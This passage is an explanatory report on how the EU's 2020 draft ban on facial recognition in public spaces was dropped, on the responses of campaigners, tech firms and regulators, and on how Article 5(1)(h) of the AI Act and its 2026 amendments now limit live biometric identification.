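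Stolton (2020), a journalist, asked the Commission on 21 January, the date of the revised draft, for records of its meetings with Microsoft. On 3 March the Secretariat-General released 22 documents about the Commission's contacts with Microsoft and Google. They include minutes of Microsoft's meetings with Vestager and with the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, an email from Microsoft dated 21 January, and a report on the internal market department's meeting with Google on 17 January, the day after the leak. The list shows that both companies had access to the Commission around the time of the revision. The documents' titles do not mention facial recognition, and because the request concerned contacts with companies, it was unlikely to produce the internal exchanges in which officials decided what to cut.

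A later request for documents yielded less. In September 2024, Fanta asked the competition department for every document on Vestager's meeting with Google on 20 January 2020, including handwritten notes (*2020-01-20 Google meeting*, Fanta 2024). The department refused the request but attached two redacted emails about arranging the meeting.

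## Reactions of civil society and industry, and what the AI Act later banned

Campaigners and companies commented on the ban within days of the leak. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, welcomed it, but mistakenly called it a "European Union proposal" when it was only an option. Neema Singh Guliani, its senior legislative counsel, argued that surveillance companies would not wait for rules before selling error-prone software to the police, so lawmakers had to stop police use first. She had a recent example in a New York Times report that American police were secretly paying a start-up, Clearview AI, to match photographs against billions of face images.

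The December clause fit this argument less well than the headlines implied, because its security exception might have let most police use continue. It also applied only to public spaces, so it probably would not have stopped a police officer at a desk from running a photograph through Clearview's database.

### Criticism of the removal

When the February draft reached the press, Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher and campaigner on biometric technology, said that the Commission seemed to have "got cold feet". In a Financial Times article also published by The Irish Times, she complained of a willingness to risk civil liberties "in the name of profit". The drafts partly support her, since officials objected that a ban would slow the uptake of the technology. But officials also had a reason that was not about profit, which was that they preferred to enforce existing data protection law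 first.

Reich argued that without a ban, police across Europe would increasingly use facial recognition as they saw fit, often on questionable readings of national law, and people would feel less free to meet and to disagree publicly with those in power. Her evidence came from Britain, which had left the EU less than three weeks earlier. Events there soon supported her argument. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal found that the rules in South Wales left too much discretion to individual officers.

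Diego Naranjo, head of policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, also warned on the day of publication against deploying mass surveillance technologies "without fully understanding their impacts on people and their rights", as quoted by Statewatch. This is an argument for a moratorium, which would give time to study those impacts.

### From a pause to a permanent ban

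Three months later, Naranjo asked for much more. In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) set out EDRi's demand for an "immediate and indefinite ban" on processing faces and other bodily features in ways that amount to mass surveillance of public places. They counted at least 15 European countries that had already experimented with systems for doing this. They wanted member states to switch these systems off, disclose any others they were planning and abandon laws that would authorise them. They also wanted the Commission to stop funding research that could contribute to mass surveillance and, if necessary, to take governments to court.

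The demand also covered more places than the December clause. Jakubowska and Naranjo expressly included online spaces, as well as shopping centres, stadiums and public transport, whose status the officials had left unclear. They also counted schools, using the high school in Marseille as a case study.

The more important difference between a ban and a moratorium is the reasoning. Under the December clause, the Commission would have used the three to five years to develop a method for assessing the technology's impacts. Jakubowska and Naranjo rejected any such assessment, writing that the Commission would not "risk assess" genocide or torture either. The comparison is extreme, but the argument is that if scanning a crowd violates the core of a fundamental right, no accuracy figure or safeguard can make it acceptable, and a study could not change that conclusion. People who think the harm depends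 on how and where police use the technology will not accept this premise, and a moratorium makes more sense for them.

Jakubowska and Naranjo also argued that the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already prohibit biometric mass surveillance, but that a ban was still needed because countries apply these laws unevenly and do not fully enforce them. An explicit ban would leave governments less room to argue that their own system is an exception.

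Jakubowska and Naranjo would still have allowed "targeted" identification checks, but how much this permits depends on what "targeted" means. If the police search a railway station for one kidnapper, they have a single target, but the cameras compare the face of everyone who walks past, including people the police don't suspect of anything. They treated indiscriminate watching without reasonable suspicion as mass surveillance, so Jakubowska and Naranjo would presumably have banned this search. The EU's legislators later decided to allow such searches.

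Like EDRi, the digital rights group Access Now asked for a permanent ban. Its *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) calls for a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

### Google's "waiting period" and Microsoft's scalpel

On 20 January 2020 Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Brad Smith both commented on the ban in Brussels. Pichai said that governments should deal with facial recognition sooner rather than later and provide a framework for it. This could be immediate, he said, "but maybe there's a waiting period" before anyone seriously considered the uses of the technology, and it was up to governments "to chart the course". His words were much weaker than Reuters' claim, in a report in The Japan Times, that the ban "won backing" from him.

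Pichai's remark that "maybe there's a waiting period" fell short of endorsing a five-year ban, since he named no number of years and did not mention public spaces. It is also unclear whether he meant that nobody should use the technology for a while or that governments could take some time before writing rules. The first reading is likelier, because he also cited possible nefarious uses as a reason for a moratorium and reportedly supported the idea in his meeting with Vestager and Timmermans.

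A ban would have had little effect on Google. The company had said in December 2019 that its cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition to other firms while it worked out policy and technical safeguards. Microsoft sold facial recognition through its cloud service, Azure, so a ban would have directly affected its customers. Each man's position matched his company's commercial interest, though that does not make either argument wrong.

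Smith compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. He wanted governments to identify particular problems and write rules for them, including rules to prevent mass surveillance. He was reluctant to stop people from using a technology that could reunite families, and mentioned charities that use it to look for missing children. The December clause would probably not have applied to a charity that compares photographs on a computer, because that doesn't involve scanning a public space.

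He also argued more generally that the only way to make technology better "is to use it". The American test at a sports venue partly supports this, because accuracy there depended heavily on where the cameras stood, which developers cannot learn from passport photographs. But developers can test software in realistic conditions without putting it into regular service. The German police did so with volunteers at Südkreuz station, and the ban's research exception might have allowed more such trials.

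The campaigners would still object even if the software were perfect. The EDPS warned that once the infrastructure is in place, operators can easily use it for other purposes, and noted that some people already wanted to use such systems against the pandemic, for example to check whether passers-by wore masks. Jakubowska and Naranjo feared that people would get used to being watched. If they are right, a few years of use could do damage that better software will not repair. Waiting has drawbacks too, and for a child whom a camera would have found, the harm may be just as permanent. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for cameras that scan everyone all the time than for a short search for one person in danger.

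### The trade associations

Google and Microsoft were both members of DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for the digital technology industry. In its reply to the White Paper consultation, the association avoided the question of a moratorium, on which the two companies had disagreed, and did not mention one in its two pages on facial recognition. It argued instead that the GDPR and the Charter already apply to remote biometric identification, and that the Commission should identify the gaps in them before proposing anything new.

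DIGITALEUROPE accepted some limits. It wanted a trained person to take any decision that affects someone's rights, such as opening a criminal investigation, and a competent body to oversee the use of the technology for surveillance. It also encouraged "a broad democratic debate" on use by government agencies in public spaces. It did not ask for a similar debate on private use, and it considered the organisations that deploy these systems, which can include police forces, better placed to judge whether a system is appropriate.

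Both DIGITALEUROPE and EDRi argued from existing law. DIGITALEUROPE read the GDPR and the Charter as safeguards that permit careful use, while EDRi read them as a prohibition that governments were ignoring. The law allows either reading because the legality of a particular use depends largely on whether it is necessary and proportionate.

Suppliers of biometric systems stated their position most clearly a few years later, when the European Parliament tried to turn the Commission's partial ban into a complete one. In *AI act*, the association Eurosmart urged legislators to return to the Commission's version and complained that Parliament had not properly evaluated the effects on internal security and on Europe's industrial leadership in the field. Police bodies do not appear to have argued publicly against the leaked draft's ban in early 2020.

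### The promised debate

The public consultation was the nearest thing to the European debate that the White Paper had promised. It closed on 14 June 2020, almost four weeks later than first planned, and the European Commission published the results on 17 July. About 28 per cent of respondents favoured a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

That is a substantial minority for the strictest possible answer, but the respondents chose to take part, and campaign groups and trade associations had both pressed their views on the Commission, so the figure is a poor measure of public opinion. Before the results came out, the EDPS and EDRi had each cited a finding by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that more than 80 per cent of Europeans were against sharing their facial image with authorities. This does not measure support for a ban either, because someone may refuse to hand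 over a photograph and still want the police to use facial recognition to look for a terrorist at a station.

The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, supported a moratorium on 29 June, two weeks after the consultation closed. He based his argument on the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before the evidence of harm is complete. He wrote that the law should forbid some high-risk uses from the outset, and that legislators should consider a temporary ban where nobody yet fully understands the effects on people and society.

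His moratorium was in some ways stricter than the dropped ban. It covered automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and keystrokes, as well as faces. It also had no fixed length and would last until an "informed and democratic debate" had taken place and the EU and its member states had all the appropriate safeguards, including a comprehensive legal framework. Unlike the ban in the December clause, it could not expire before the rules were ready, but it could continue indefinitely if governments never agreed on them.

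Pressure for a permanent ban grew while the Commission was drafting its bill. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reports that 116 members of the European Parliament wrote to von der Leyen on 8 March 2021 in support of campaigners' calls. In a letter included in Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed*, campaigners reminded the Commission of the debate it had promised and cited more than 43,500 signatures on a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must respond to once it has a million signatures.

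The Commission's bill, presented in April 2021, proposed to ban police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. Wiewiórowski regretted that it had not addressed his call for a moratorium, according to GRC World Forums. Biometric Update's *Ban biometrics from public spaces, EU data protection authorities recommend* reports that by June he and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, were recommending a general ban. The change is understandable, since he had wanted a pause until a legal framework existed, and now that the Commission had proposed one, the argument was about what it should permit.

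### What the AI Act prohibits

The final AI Act stayed closer to the Commission's bill than to Parliament's complete ban. Its rule on facial recognition, Article 5(1)(h), has applied since 2 February 2025 and differs from the ban in the leaked draft in almost every respect. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* gives the rule's full text.

| | Ban in the December draft | AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
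| Who | Public and private operators | Anyone using it for law enforcement |
| What | Facial recognition, with no distinction between live and later matching | Live identification only, by face or other bodily features |
| How long | For example, three to five years | No end date |
| Exceptions | Research and security, the latter apparently subject to a court decision | Three listed purposes, under a national law and with authorisation for each use |

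The police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to counter an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may use it to find suspects or convicted offenders only for listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit it to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

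Under this rule, the German government could not have carried out its station plan as drafted. Searches under immigration law fall under none of the three purposes, and many wanted people are not suspected of a sufficiently serious offence. Permanent scanning at 134 stations would also be very hard to reconcile with the limits on time and place. The Federal Police could still scan one station for a few days to find an abducted child, if Germany had passed a law allowing this and a judge had agreed.

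The AI Act is much stricter on the police than the December clause would have been with an unconditional security exception, but it is more lenient on private operators. The December ban would have covered a supermarket that scans customers' faces for known shoplifters, whereas Article 5(1)(h) covers it only if it is acting for law enforcement. The GDPR still applies to the supermarket, as it did in 2020.

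Even the industry group DIGITALEUROPE has overstated the rule. Its *AI in the workplace recommendations* (2025) lists real-time biometric identification among the systems that the Act "completely prohibits" and presents this as a protection for employees. The prohibition does not cover an employer who scans faces at the factory gate for its own purposes.

Article 5 also prohibits practices that the December clause did not cover. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, as Clearview did. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The EDPS had raised the issue of emotion detection in 2020, but this ban does not cover a camera that guesses the mood of passengers at a station.

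### The rule at the end of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(h) unchanged. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date these bans begin to apply. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

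Each member state decides whether to allow live identification, for which of the three purposes and for which offences, and may also pass stricter rules. Police can use the exceptions only where national law allows it. National authorities must report each year how many authorisations courts granted or refused, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on these figures, which will be the best evidence of whether the exceptions are used only rarely.

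The amendments matter more for later matching, where police record a crowd and search the footage afterwards. The AI Act classes this as high-risk but does not prohibit it. The main obligations for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, police who search footage this way must comply with data protection law and national law, much as they did when officials wrote the December draft.
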